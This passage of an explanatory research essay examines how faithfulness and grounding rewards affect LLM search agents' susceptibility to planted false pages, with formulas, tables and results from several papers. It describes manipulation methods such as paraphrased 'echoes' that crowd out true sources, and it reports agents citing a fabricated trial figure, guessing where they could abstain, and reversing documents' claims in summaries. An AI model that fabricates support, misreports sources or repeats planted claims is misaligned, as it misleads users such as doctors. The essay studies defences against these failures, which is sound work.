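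In long research tasks, models often fail to use their ability to spot misleading documents. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) kept only false documents that five models with web search had all identified as misleading. Three of those models were then used as research agents. A single such document raised the share of reports endorsing its false conclusion from 0% to 54.7%, averaged over six set-ups. In one agent framework, adding an instruction to verify evidence reduced the rate from 60–76% to 37–57%, depending on the model.

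A good prompt is therefore a real defence for well-known facts and a partial one elsewhere. Dai and colleagues tested ready-made models, so their results don't show whether a prompt cancels the effect of a grounding reward. Testing that would require giving the same model the same prompt before and after training with the reward. One reason for concern is that Pham and colleagues trained their model with an instruction to use only the passages, which is the opposite of what self-correction requires.

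### The fault may lie in the ranking

One could also blame the search engine, rather than the reward, because it returned the false page. Yang and colleagues found support for this when they added eight paraphrases of a false claim, known as echoes because they add no independent evidence, to a collection of Wikipedia passages. Agents switched from a correct answer to the false one in 25% to 34% of cases when they still retrieved the original passage that settles the question, and in 70% to 85% when they didn't. The echoes did most of their damage by crowding the original out of the top results.

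But the model's behavior is part of the problem too, because the echoes also made agents stop searching earlier. And moving a false page down the search results may achieve little if the agent reads all of them. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, agents adopted the false conclusion 66.2% of the time when the misleading documents were at the top of the results and 64.5% when they were at the bottom.

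If a manipulated page reaches the model in a fraction $r$ of cases, and the model follows it in a fraction $f$ of those, the attack succeeds with probability $r \times f$. With $r$ at 10%, grounding training that raises $f$ from 0.60 to 0.95 raises the success rate from 6% to 9.5%. Better ranking lowers both rates, but attacks still succeed about 58% more often after the training.

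## Training models to follow the page over their memory

The argument's first premise is that training with a grounding reward raises f, the rate at which a model follows a page that contradicts its memory. Some researchers train for this directly by creating deliberately false passages and rewarding the model for answering from them. Their results therefore show how far training can raise f, not how far an ordinary grounding reward raises it.

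The researchers want models to use the text they receive, but in 2024 many models didn't. When *Context-DPO* asked GPT-4o questions about single facts and supplied a false passage with each, the model gave the passage's answer only 12.1% of the time. That would be a serious fault if the passage were a company's new price list and the model remembered last year's. Like the texts in tests of support, the training passages are false because the model could answer from memory if they were true.

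### From a true passage to a training pair

*Context-DPO* turns a known fact into a training example in four steps:

1. Take a fact from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Bobby Moore, country of citizenship, United Kingdom". The researchers collected about 30,000 of these, starting from heavily visited Wikipedia pages so that models would remember them well.
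2. Have GPT-4 write a description of the subject that includes the fact.
3. Replace the object with another of the same type wherever it appears. Moore, an English footballer, becomes an American one.
4. Write two answers to a question about the passage. The "faithful" answer follows the false passage and makes Moore an American. The "stubborn" answer gives the truth.

The benchmark built this way, ConFiQA, has 6,000 questions about single facts and 12,000 that link two to four facts. In one of the harder questions, the passage falsely describes Moore as an American and Željko Komšić, a Bosnian politician, as president of the United States. The question is who heads the country where Moore is a citizen. A model that follows the passage will answer Komšić, while one that relies on its memory will answer Charles III.

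The model then learns to prefer the faithful answer through DPO, which lowers the average of this loss over all the training pairs:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y_w) - r(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad r(y) = \ln\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

Here $y_w$ is the faithful answer and $y_l$ the stubborn one. Given the false passage and its question, the model in training assigns probability $p(y)$ to an answer $y$, and the original model assigns it $p_0(y)$. So $r(y)$ is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if less likely. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model drifts from the original, and the logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

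At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and both logarithms are 0. Since $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, the loss is $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.693$. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the faithful answer and halves that of the stubborn one, the expression inside $\sigma$ becomes $0.1 \times (\ln 2 - \ln 0.5) \approx 0.139$, and the loss falls to about 0.626. The loss keeps falling as the model shifts more probability from the stubborn answer to the faithful one.

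The formula does not depend on which answer is true. If we swapped the two answers, the same loss would train a model to keep the answer it remembers and reject the one in the passage.

### What the scores mean to an attacker

The table gives the results on single-fact questions. A response counts as following the passage only if it gives the passage's answer without negating it or mentioning the true answer.

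| Model | Followed the false passage, before | After | Gave the true answer, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 61.5% | 92.3% | 25.6% | 3.3% |
| Llama3-8B | 35.8% | 69.7% | 44.3% | 12.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3% | 78.6% | 40.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0% | 74.3% | 43.3% | 11.6% |

Counting only the responses in these two groups gives a rough estimate of f, which rose from about 45% to 85% for Llama3-8B and from about 36% to 86% for Qwen2-7B.

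The comparison between the two answers seems to matter a great deal. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on the faithful answers alone, it followed the passage 24.8% of the time, hardly more than before. The effect of the full method also carried over to Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. On altered passages for those questions, the share of Llama3-8B's responses containing the passage's answer rose from 60.7% to 98.4%.

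If an attacker had planted these passages, the "after" column would show the attack's success rate. For Qwen2-7B, that rate tripled with training. The researchers count this increase as an improvement and recommend making the training a standard part of developing models.

The setup still differs considerably from a real attack. The models were small and dated from 2024 or earlier, a program made the swaps without any intent to deceive, and the passage was already in the model's input. The researchers note that they haven't tested the method extensively in typical retrieval systems. There may also be less room for f to rise in newer models like those Jeripity Venkata tested, which already adopted most false sentences.

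The researchers also report that the training did not harm truthfulness. On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, Llama3-8B's main score went from 40.8% to 41.4% and Mistral-7B's from 54.7% to 52.7%. But this test supplied no passages, so it shows only that the trained models still knew about as much as before. That knowledge is little protection against misleading passages if a model has learned to set it aside whenever a passage is present, as the models mostly did on ConFiQA.

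A careful assistant might give a third kind of answer, saying that the passage calls Moore an American but that he was British. The user would then know both what the page says and that it is wrong. ConFiQA's scoring would not count this answer as following the passage, because it mentions the true answer. The training pairs also include no answer of this kind for the model to prefer.

### CANOE: the same lesson as a reward

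In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use reinforcement learning instead of pairs. For their method, CANOE, GPT-4o used Wikidata facts to write 10,000 training questions and the passages to answer them from. Some passages state the answer directly, some require the model to combine several facts, some are mixed with passages on other subjects, and some are false.

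For each question the model writes out its reasoning, then a long answer in full sentences, then a short answer of a few words. The reward is the sum of three parts, each worth 0 or 1:

- The accuracy reward pays if the short answer exactly matches the reference answer.
- The proxy reward pays if the long answer is good enough to replace the passage. The system puts it in the passage's place, asks the question again and checks whether the model still reaches the reference answer.
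- The format reward pays if the response has the required layout.

The proxy reward is needed because a simple rule can't judge free-form sentences. When Si and colleagues trained with ordinary GRPO on short answers, the model started copying pieces of the passage, much as Pham and colleagues' model did under the plain share-supported reward. GPT-4o rated the quality of its long answers at 23.5 out of 100, compared with 64.3 before training and 79.7 with the full CANOE reward.

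When a passage is false, the reference answer is the false one it gives. If a passage says that Super Mario comes from Canada, a response that gives Canada in both answers gets a reward of 3, while a response that gives Japan, the true answer, gets only 1, for its layout. In a group of four responses split evenly between the two, the mean reward is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so each "Canada" response has an advantage of +1 and each "Japan" response has −1, and training makes "Canada" more likely.

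One of the tests, *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025), came from another team. For each of its school science questions, a language model wrote several paragraphs of made-up evidence for a wrong answer. One question asks why a tree branch floats on water. Its passage argues that wood is magnetic and mentions early shipbuilders who used magnetized wood, and the benchmark marks "wood is magnetic" as correct. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly without a passage, but when given one, it gave the passage's answer only 47.5% of the time.

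Si and colleagues compared Llama-3-8B before training, after CANOE, and after their own run of Context-DPO. The table shows how often each version gave the answer the test counts as correct.

| Test | Before | After CANOE | After Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA, false passages | 58.2% | 80.9% | 72.9% |
| FaithEval, made-up evidence | 52.0% | 74.6% | 37.5% |
| FiQA, the true versions of ConFiQA's passages | 59.3% | 84.9% | 59.5% |
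| FollowRAG, noisy retrieved passages | 44.8% | 51.7% | 43.8% |

CANOE made the model better at using true passages but also more likely to repeat false ones. The improvement on retrieved passages helps anyone who asks ordinary questions, while the 22.6-point rise on FaithEval is close to what we would expect from the first premise. But FaithEval's prompt tells the model to use only the passage, so part of the rise may come from the model obeying the user better. An assistant searching the web may not be given that instruction.

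Context-DPO training made Llama-3-8B follow ConFiQA's short altered descriptions more often, but it also made the model choose the answer backed by FaithEval's long, argued passages less often. Qwen2.5-7B's FaithEval score fell too, from 56.1% to 45.7%. The scores don't show whether the models resisted the evidence or handled multiple-choice questions worse. Either way, training can raise f on one kind of page without raising it on another, and an attacker's page may not resemble the ones in the training data.

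Si and colleagues ran another experiment that comes close to testing an ordinary grounding reward. They replaced the false training passages with the same number of true ones and changed nothing else. Average accuracy on the short-answer tests was 67.8%, compared with 73.1% for full CANOE and 51.9% for the untrained model, so most of the gain didn't depend on rewarding false answers. But this average combines tests with true and false passages. The FaithEval score alone would show whether training on true passages also makes a model accept made-up evidence.

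Faithfulness can also protect users, and two other FaithEval tasks measure this. In one, the passage lacks the answer and the model should respond "unknown". In the other, two documents give different answers and the model should respond "conflict". OpenAI's GPT-4 models spotted the conflict 89% of the time on average, compared with 6% for Microsoft's small Phi-3 models. But when Ming and colleagues added the instruction to report conflicts to questions with ordinary passages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 90% to 85%.

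A combined FaithEval score includes two habits that would hinder an attacker: recognizing when the text doesn't answer the question and reporting when it contradicts itself. It also includes one that would help an attacker, which is following the text even when it contradicts known facts. CANOE mainly trains this last habit. Its mixed passages describe different subjects rather than making conflicting claims about the same one, and every training question has a reference answer taken from the text, so the model is never rewarded for reporting a conflict.

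### Making false passages in bulk

False training passages now take little time or computing power to make. In *Faithfulness-QA*, Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) made 99,094 of them from two existing question collections, SQuAD and TriviaQA. An AI research agent did the work under human supervision. Its program finds the name, place, date or number that answers a question, picks a replacement of the same type from a bank of 76,953, and swaps it in throughout the passage. The whole process took about five and a half hours on one machine without a graphics processor.

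Ju and colleagues list implausible passages among the dataset's limits. In one about Lourdes, the Virgin Mary appears in 1858 to "Kiyomori" instead of Saint Bernadette. In another, about the actor David Soul, the program replaced every "Chicago" with "Amritsar", so the text says he was born in "Amritsar, Illinois" and mentions the "Amritsar White Sox". All 200 randomly chosen passages passed a check, but it only covered things such as whether the new name was present and the old one was gone.

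The implausible passages may be the most troubling for someone worried about manipulation. A reader who knows that Amritsar is in India would take "Amritsar, Illinois" as a sign that something is wrong with the page. A model trained on such passages would earn its reward by ignoring that sign. It is unknown whether the model would then ignore similar signs on a manipulated page, because Ju and colleagues left training a model on the dataset to future work.

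### Following the page and reading it well

A model can also abandon its memory and still misread the page. In *FaithfulRAG*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) sorted the mistakes models made when a passage contradicted their memory into over-confidence errors, where the model answers from memory and ignores the passage, and incorrect-match errors, where it gives up its memory but takes the wrong information from the passage. They then tested existing methods for making a model follow the text, either through the prompt or by changing how it picks each word (decoding). The table shows error rates on two question sets, MuSiQue and SQuAD.

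| Method | Over-confidence, MuSiQue | Over-confidence, SQuAD | Incorrect match, MuSiQue | Incorrect match, SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6% | 16.4% | 5.2% | 7.1% |
| Prompting | 9.0% | 9.0% | 6.4% | 14.1% |
| Decoding | 7.3% | 9.0% | 14.3% | 16.4% |

On average, over-confidence errors fell by 6.4 percentage points and incorrect matches rose by 6.7, so total errors hardly changed. The paper's summary swaps these two averages. Zhang and colleagues think the methods suppress what the model remembers without helping it understand how the passage differs, which leaves it less able to judge what it reads. None of these methods involves training, so CANOE and Context-DPO may not replace one kind of error with the other.

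Zhang and colleagues' method has the model write down what it knows, find the parts of the passage that bear on those facts, and reason about the differences before answering. This reduced both kinds of error. The correct answer in these tests is still the one in the altered passage, so better scores don't show that the method protects against false pages. With this method, Llama 3.1 8B chose FaithEval's made-up answers 79.8% of the time, up from 63.3%. When they had the model reason step by step instead, average accuracy was 17.1 points lower than with the full method. They attribute the difference to the model becoming distrustful of passages that contradicted it. That distrust lowers accuracy in these tests, but it would be useful against a manipulated page.

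Conversely, pushing a model towards its memory can make it less likely to follow the page. *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods that adjust a model's internal activations or word probabilities so that it states facts it learned in training more accurately. One of them, TruthX, raised Llama 2 7B's main TruthfulQA score from 37.6% to 54.2%. The researchers then gave the model false updates in the prompt, such as that Stan Lee created the wrestling programme *WWE Velocity*, and asked questions whose answers depended on them. In one version of the test, the model answered in line with the updates 82.5% of the time without TruthX and 26.5% with it. All the methods they tried lowered this score.

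The TruthX model would serve users better when the page is false and worse when the page contains a genuine correction.

### When models rewrite the text they were given

The best argument for training models to follow the text is that they sometimes change what it says without telling the reader. Zahraei and colleagues, who found that models summarize documents less faithfully when they disagree with them, also recorded how the summaries went wrong. Before preference training, Tulu-3 70B faithfully summarized 90.9% of documents with false or prejudiced claims on subjects such as health, science and social groups. After it, the figure fell to 36.3%, and in 46.9% of cases the summary stated the opposite of the document's claim without telling the reader.

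That harms anyone who needs to know what the document claims. Models alter ordinary writing less drastically. In tests on 328 real posts containing health misinformation, seven models were unfaithful in 37% to 46% of direct summaries, but they mostly softened the claims and almost never reversed them.

Zahraei and colleagues tried a remedy similar to Context-DPO. They rebuilt the preference pairs so that the preferred answer was the faithful summary of a document the model disagreed with. This cut the gap in faithfulness between documents the model agreed with and those it disagreed with from 21.6 to 10.7 percentage points.

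But their definition of faithful is broader than ConFiQA's, since a summary still counts if it reports the claim and adds a separate note that the claim is wrong. When they told models to add no knowledge, opinion or judgement of their own, Gemma-3 12B became 26.3 points less faithful on one group of sensitive documents, partly because the instruction ruled out such notes. They also limit their argument to requests to report what a source contains. If someone asks whether to drink bleach, they think the model should step in. A reward built on this distinction could encourage accurate reporting without encouraging the model to endorse a false page.

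### An attack without a false page

Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* that a faithfulness reward made small reasoning models more robust under "adversarial attacks", which sounds like direct evidence against the first premise. Their method, FaithRL, gives every reasoning step −1 if the final answer is wrong. If the answer is right, each sentence of the reasoning gets +1 if a checker finds that the passage supports it and −1 otherwise, with penalties for repetition.

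To build the attack, the researchers looked for cases in which a model had answered a question about a news article correctly but had written an unsupported sentence along the way. GPT-5.2 then wrote new questions about the same article, designed to bring out that misreading. After training with FaithRL, 65.5% of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's answers to these questions were supported by the article, compared with 40.5% before training and 52.9% after training with a reward for correct answers alone. Accuracy rose from 25.4% before training to 40.1% with FaithRL.

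This kind of faithfulness is agreement between the model's output and a passage that nobody has tampered with. The gains show that a faithfulness reward can make a model read more carefully, which helps users when the page has not been manipulated. When it has, a model that reads more carefully may just report the page's false claim more accurately. Like the plain share-supported reward, this one could also discourage the model from expressing doubt about a page.

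### The experiment still to be done

None of these papers trains one base model with and without a faithfulness reward and then tests both versions on realistic manipulated pages. Si and colleagues come closest with FaithEval, but its false evidence is about school science, and the model sees no competing pages and is told to rely on that evidence.

A better test could reuse their method. Researchers would train one copy of a model with CANOE's false passages and another with true passages only, then compare both with the untrained model. All three would get the same ordinary assistant prompt and the same search results, which would include honest pages and one written to promote, say, a clinic. If the copy trained on true passages recommended the clinic no more often than the untrained model did, the first premise would not hold for that reward.

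## Rewards for search agents that cite and verify

A search agent finds its own pages, so its reward affects what it looks for, when it stops, and how it uses the text. Yang and colleagues tested such agents on questions like this one: in what year did the person that William Flannery was an architect for enter the publishing business? The agent has to find out that Flannery worked for William Randolph Hearst, and then that Hearst entered publishing in 1887. An outcome reward is 1 for "1887" and 0 for any other answer, regardless of what the agent read.

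Outcome rewards have an advantage against manipulation because the developer fixes the reference answer before training, so an agent that repeats a false year planted on a web page gets no reward. But a lucky guess, or a correct answer with made-up citations, gets the same reward as a correct answer backed by real sources.

### Right answers with made-up support

In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a medical search agent from Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned it on examples from stronger models, then trained it further with an outcome reward. This second stage raised its average accuracy on four sets of medical questions from 69.6% to 74.6%. But the share of claims in its explanations that were uncited or unsupported by the cited text rose from 16.5% to 31.8%.

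In one case, the agent had to choose a treatment for a diabetic patient who had had a heart attack. It correctly chose metformin with empagliflozin, and justified empagliflozin by saying that it cut major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. The agent had never looked up the trial, which found a 14% cut in those events and a 38% cut in cardiovascular deaths. A doctor reading the answer would greatly overestimate how much the drug reduces major cardiovascular events.

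*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) studied three other search agents trained for correct answers and similarly found that accuracy doesn't ensure faithful citation.

### MedAgent-R1's faithfulness gate

Chen, Zhang and Cai's remedy is to pay for a correct answer only if the explanation passes a check:

$$R = r_{\text{acc}}\cdot\mathbf{1}[r_{\text{faith}}>0] + 0.2\,r_{\text{valid}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{faith}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{concise}}$$

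- $r_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.
- $r_{\text{faith}}$ depends on a checker that estimates, for each claim in the explanation, the probability that a cited passage supports it. If every claim scores above 0.7, $r_{\text{faith}}$ is the average score. If even one doesn't, $r_{\text{faith}}$ is −0.5.
- $r_{\text{valid}}$ is the share of searches that returned relevant text.
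- $r_{\text{concise}}$ falls from 0 to −1 as the number of searches rises to eight.

Suppose the agent answers correctly after three relevant searches, and every claim scores 0.9. It earns 1 + 0.2 + 0.45 − 0.04 = 1.61. If it adds one claim from memory, it loses the credit for its correct answer and earns 0 + 0.2 − 0.25 − 0.04 = −0.09.

With this reward, unsupported claims fell to 4.7% and accuracy was 75.1%, slightly higher than with the outcome reward. With only the gate removed, the rate of unsupported claims was 12.8%.

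The researchers also tested how much each version depended on the retrieved text by removing it or replacing it with text for unrelated questions.

| Training | Accuracy, normal text | Unrelated text | No text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 69.6% | 61.3% | 57.9% |
| Outcome reward | 74.6% | 69.4% | 67.8% |
| Faithfulness gate | 75.1% | 58.5% | 54.6% |

This is some of the best evidence for the argument's first premise, because the last two versions share a base model but differ in their reward. The gated agent relied much more on its pages. With no text, it answered 13 percentage points fewer questions correctly than the outcome-trained agent. Some of this gap may come from the gated agent declining to answer, since it is instructed to report insufficient evidence. Unrelated text also isn't false evidence, so the test doesn't show how often the gated agent would adopt a planted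 claim.

This dependence is a good thing in the agent's intended setting, where it searches clinical guidelines, drug labels, medical databases and summaries of published research. Strangers can't easily add pages to these sources.

### Citation-aware rubric rewards

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, reward citations without letting them outweigh the answer. Their citation-aware rubric reward, CaRR, starts with a language model that splits each training question into single facts. The Flannery question would give two: Flannery was an architect for X, and X entered the publishing business in year Y. Once the agent has answered, a judge model checks each fact in three steps:

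1. The answer must name everything the fact leaves open, which is X for the first fact and both X and Y for the second.
2. The cited pages must support the fact with those names filled in.
3. Supported facts must link it to the final answer.

The last step stops the agent from collecting credit for true but irrelevant facts. The rubric score is the share of facts that pass all three, and the full reward is

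$$R = 0.7\,R_o + 0.3\,R_o\,\hat{R}_r$$

where $R_o$ is the outcome reward and $\hat{R}_r$ is the rubric score divided by the best score in the group of answers. A correct answer with no support earns 0.7, a correct answer with the best support earns 1, and a wrong answer earns nothing.

On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, an agent with 30 billion parameters scored 24.8% after this training and 18.9% after training with the outcome reward alone. When the researchers also gave the rubric reward to wrong answers, their smaller agent scored 13.3%, compared with 17.5% under the full method and 14.7% under the outcome reward alone. When few answers in a group were correct, some wrong but well-cited answers scored above the group's average, so training made them more likely.

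### What a false page earns

Suppose someone plants a page that says Hearst entered publishing in 1890. The table shows the value of each reward for three answers. For the share-supported reward, the answer is a single sentence giving the year. For the gate, the agent makes three relevant searches and its supported claims score 0.9.

| Answer | Outcome reward | Share supported | MedAgent-R1's gate | CaRR |
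|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1887, citing an honest page | 1 | 1 | 1.61 | 1 |
| 1890, citing the planted page | 0 | 1 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 1887 from memory, with no support | 1 | 0 | −0.09 | 0.7 |

The gate gives the highest reward to the true answer with honest support. But if the agent finds only the planted page, repeating the false year gets a reward 0.70 higher than explaining the true one from memory. The agent could avoid this by answering 1887 and listing only claims it can cite, because the formula checks the answer and the explanation separately.

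CaRR gives no reward for the answer 1890, but it can reward a false intermediate step, because the names the agent finds don't have to match the true ones. If a planted page named a different employer for Flannery, and that employer had also entered publishing in 1887, an agent citing the page could receive the full reward.

Both methods need a reference answer, which a long research report doesn't have. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains an agent to write such reports, and part of its reward comes from a judge that scores each claim 1, 0.5 or 0 against the snippets it cites. A false claim can earn the full score if the snippet it cites contains the same error. Zhu, Wei and colleagues' *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) includes citations and related checks in its reward but gives more weight to meeting a list of criteria, which a language model derives from documents it has retrieved on the topic. A report meets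 the factual criteria by stating what those documents support, so if a document is wrong, the agent may earn reward for repeating the error.

### Crediting only what the model writes

The plain share-supported reward also pays for copying, and Pham and colleagues explain why with a short formula. Let $\rho$ be the share of an answer's sentences that the model copied from its passages, $s_c$ the share of copied sentences that the checker accepts, and $s_a$ the share it accepts of those the model wrote itself. The reward is then

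$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

Human checkers found that 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of other sentences in one collection of answers were unsupported. If the reward is the share of sentences that are supported, then at those rates a model receives an average of 0.878 when it copies nothing, 0.930 when it copies half its sentences, and 0.981 when it copies everything. Copying more raises the reward without making the sentences the model writes itself any more reliable.

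Simply penalizing copying didn't work. Qwen3.5-9B responded by declining 64.5% of the questions in one test, up from 6.1%. The researchers' solution, Authored-Sentence Credit, pays for a sentence only if it passes three tests:

- Less than half of its words are in runs of five or more words copied from the passages.
- The checker wouldn't accept it on the basis of the question alone. This rules out empty sentences such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.
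- The passages support it. The credit rises from 0 when the checker is 50% confident to 1 when it is certain.

Authored-Sentence Credit changes how the reward enters training. Ordinary GRPO gives every sentence the advantage of the whole answer, so a copied sentence in a good answer becomes more likely too. Authored-Sentence Credit instead compares each sentence with all the other sentences written for the same question, and a sentence that receives no reward ranks last.

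On average across five question sets, 2.9% of the sentences Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself were unsupported by the passages, down from 4.7%. It also copied less than before and wrote more supported sentences of its own, up from 2.2 to 3.0 per answer.

This solves the copying problem but does little against a planted page. A model would earn nothing for copying the sentence about 1890 but full credit for rewording it. Training also cut the share of questions the model declined from 4.9% to 0.2%, and an attacker would benefit from a model that almost always answers. The trained model declined less often even when the passages didn't contain the answer, and the researchers' judge preferred the original model's refusals in those cases.

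### Eight echoes of a false claim

Yang and colleagues tested how search agents behave when someone has planted pages. The agents searched a copy of English Wikipedia, split into 21 million 100-word passages. Each agent could search up to four times and saw the top three passages each time.

For each of 1,114 multi-step questions, a language model wrote a short passage asserting a wrong answer without evidence, then paraphrased it into as many as eight echoes. The Wikipedia passage with the true answer stayed in the collection. The researchers also made echoes of the true answer by substituting it for the wrong one in the same text, so neither the wording nor the number of copies showed which claim was false.

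On questions an agent had answered correctly without echoes, eight echoes made it switch to the false answer 58% to 73% of the time across five base models and seven released agents. A single echo did so 29% to 48% of the time in the four models examined most closely. Larger models did no better. With eight echoes, Qwen2.5-32B switched 63% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 61%.

One of the agents, Search-R1, is Qwen2.5-7B trained with an outcome reward for exactly matching the reference answer. It switched 48% of the time with one echo and 66% with eight, four to five percentage points more than the original model. Yang and colleagues attribute this to training on clean collections, which rewards stopping at the first passage that states an answer.

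The evidence that agents switch answers often is stronger than the evidence that outcome training makes them switch more. With eight echoes, exact-match training raised the switch rate for Qwen2.5-3B from 62.5% to 71.5% but lowered it for Llama-3.1-8B from 70.0% to 66.7%. The comparison of Search-R1 with Qwen2.5-7B also uses different questions for each model, because it counts only those the model got right without echoes, about 26% for Search-R1 and 18% for Qwen2.5-7B. Search-R1's answers to the extra questions may be easier to overturn.

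The effect on abstention was much larger. The researchers deleted the passages that gave the answer and told the agents they could abstain. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47% of these questions before exact-match training, and on 3% to 14% after 100 training steps. A wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0, so guessing earns more on average whenever the guess has any chance of being right. But the original model wasn't good at judging when to abstain either, since all the models abstained only 5 to 10 points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was there.

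These results seem to conflict with MedAgent-R1, where the outcome reward made the agent rely less on its pages. What the models already know may explain the difference. The medical agent could answer two thirds of its questions without any text, so it could often earn the reward from memory. The Wikipedia questions are far more obscure, and the quickest way to earn the reward there is to take an answer from the first passage that contains one. An outcome reward can therefore raise or lower f, depending on whether memory or the retrieved text is usually right in training.

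### Most agents never reach the original passage

Echoes work mainly by keeping agents from retrieving the true passage. Three agents studied more closely retrieved it in 53% to 72% of cases with one echo, and in 20% to 31% with eight. When they did retrieve it, eight echoes were no more persuasive than one.

On the Flannery question, Search-R1's first search returned three echoes giving 1890, and it answered 1890 without searching for Hearst. Echoes reduced Search-R1's average number of searches from about 2.5 to 1.9, whether they repeated a false answer or the true one.

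More searching helps only if the agent looks for the right thing. When the researchers forced Search-R1 to search at least three times, it found the true passage in 29.5% of cases with eight echoes, up from 13.3%, but still switched 55.5% of the time. In another example, the question was who wrote a song recorded by Brandi Carlile, and the echoes named Tim Hanseroth instead of Phil Hanseroth. Search-R1 searched for Tim Hanseroth, found that he had written songs for Carlile, and took this as confirmation.

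### EchoSpec's remedy

EchoSpec trains agents on altered versions of the collection, each with a known right response:

| Change to the collection | Response the reward counts as right |
|---|---|
| Copies of the original passage added | The true answer |
| Echoes of a false answer added | The true answer |
| Echoes of the true answer added | The true answer |
| Original passage deleted | Abstain |
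| Original passage rewritten to give another answer | The rewritten answer |

An agent can't learn from a reward for searching past repeated content if it never does so. The researchers therefore had Qwen2.5-32B work through questions that required this, with a hint naming the articles to look up. They then fine-tuned the agent on 3,582 successful runs with the hints removed.

Reinforcement learning came next, with this reward:

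- 1 for the right answer after retrieving the original passage, or for abstaining when that passage is gone
- 0.25 for the right answer without retrieving the original passage
- 0 for abstaining when the question can be answered
- −λ for a wrong answer, with λ set to 0.1

The agent also earned a bonus for retrieving the original passage and the articles that lead to it, whatever it answered.

The penalty λ determines how confident the agent should be before answering. Suppose it has retrieved the original passage and its answer has probability $p$ of being right. The expected reward for answering is

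$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)(-\lambda) = p(1+\lambda) - \lambda$$

Abstaining earns 0, so answering is better when $p > \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. The bonus doesn't affect this threshold, because the agent gets it whether it answers or abstains. With λ at 0.1, the threshold is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. If the agent hasn't retrieved the original passage, a right answer earns only 0.25 and the threshold rises to 0.1/0.35, or about 29%. Exact-match training corresponds to a λ of 0, where any guess is worth making. A developer who wanted answers only when they were more likely right than wrong would set λ to 1.

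Ordinary GRPO would cancel the effect of this penalty's size because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If three answers in a group of four are wrong and the fourth is an abstention, the mean reward is −0.75λ and the standard deviation is about 0.43λ, so the abstention gets an advantage of about +1.7 whether λ is 0.1 or 10. When the researchers tried ordinary GRPO, the agent soon abstained on 61% to 79% of questions it could have answered. They therefore subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation.

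The table gives the main results for agents based on Qwen2.5-7B. The figures for the first two differ slightly from those in the paper's initial diagnosis.

| Agent | Switched, 1 echo | Switched, 8 echoes | Found the original, 8 echoes | Correct, 8 echoes | Abstained, original deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.9% | 58.8% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 49.2% |
| Search-R1 | 46.0% | 69.1% | 13.3% | 6.8% | 0.2% |
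| Exact-match training on EchoSpec's questions | 35.2% | 67.7% | 15.9% | 8.1% | 1.4% |
| EchoSpec | 14.3% | 28.9% | 25.8% | 16.7% | 37.6% |

Search-R1 used its own prompt here, which doesn't give it the option to abstain. With a prompt that does, it abstained on 36.6% of the questions whose evidence had been deleted.

EchoSpec roughly halved the switching rate with eight echoes and worked about as well on Llama-3.1-8B. On seven ordinary question sets, the Qwen agent was right 47.1% of the time when it answered, compared with 38.4% for Search-R1. It abstained more, so it got fewer questions right overall (34.9% compared with 38.4%).

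The agent is still far from safe. With eight echoes, it found the original passage only about a quarter of the time and answered one question in six correctly. It switched 38.8% of the time when the echoes came from a language model that hadn't written its training examples, compared with 19.0% otherwise. An attacker's pages would probably differ even more from those examples.

### A stricter grounding reward

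In these experiments, the agents that followed echoes had mostly trained on an outcome reward, which gives no credit for support. EchoSpec's reward is a grounding reward, but stricter than the share-supported kind. It deducts 0.1 when the agent answers 1890, even though an echo fully supports that answer. The results suggest that a reward can make agents more resistant if it distinguishes the original source from pages that repeat a claim, and they aren't evidence against grounding rewards in general.

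However, requiring the original passage may not have helped much. When the researchers gave the full reward for right answers without this requirement, the agent switched 31.1% of the time with eight echoes, compared with 32.4% in the matching run with the full method. Leaving out the practice runs raised the rate to 69.4%, and leaving out the reinforcement learning raised it to 47.2%. Practice at searching past echoes, followed by rewards for doing so, seems to matter more than requiring the original passage.

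The method also depends on knowing which passage is the original. The researchers could take this from the question collections, but on the open web somebody would have to decide it for every question. And if an attacker edits the original, the reward for rewritten passages trains the agent to repeat the edit. EchoSpec's agent gave the rewritten answer on 13.5% of questions in one test set and 16.9% in the other, compared with 7.9% and 10.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. A user wants the rewritten answer when the edit is a genuine update.

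The closest available test of an agent trained with an ordinary citation reward is of AWA-RL, the method in *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026). A judge scores whether the cited documents contain every step needed to reach the answer, and this score outweighs the answer's correctness 3 to 2. Yang and colleagues found that the released agent switched 48.4% of the time with one echo, the second-highest rate of the seven released agents, and 58.6% of the time with eight echoes, the lowest. The citation reward didn't make the agent immune, but telling whether it helped or hurt would require a version trained the same way without that reward.

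### The checker reads the page too

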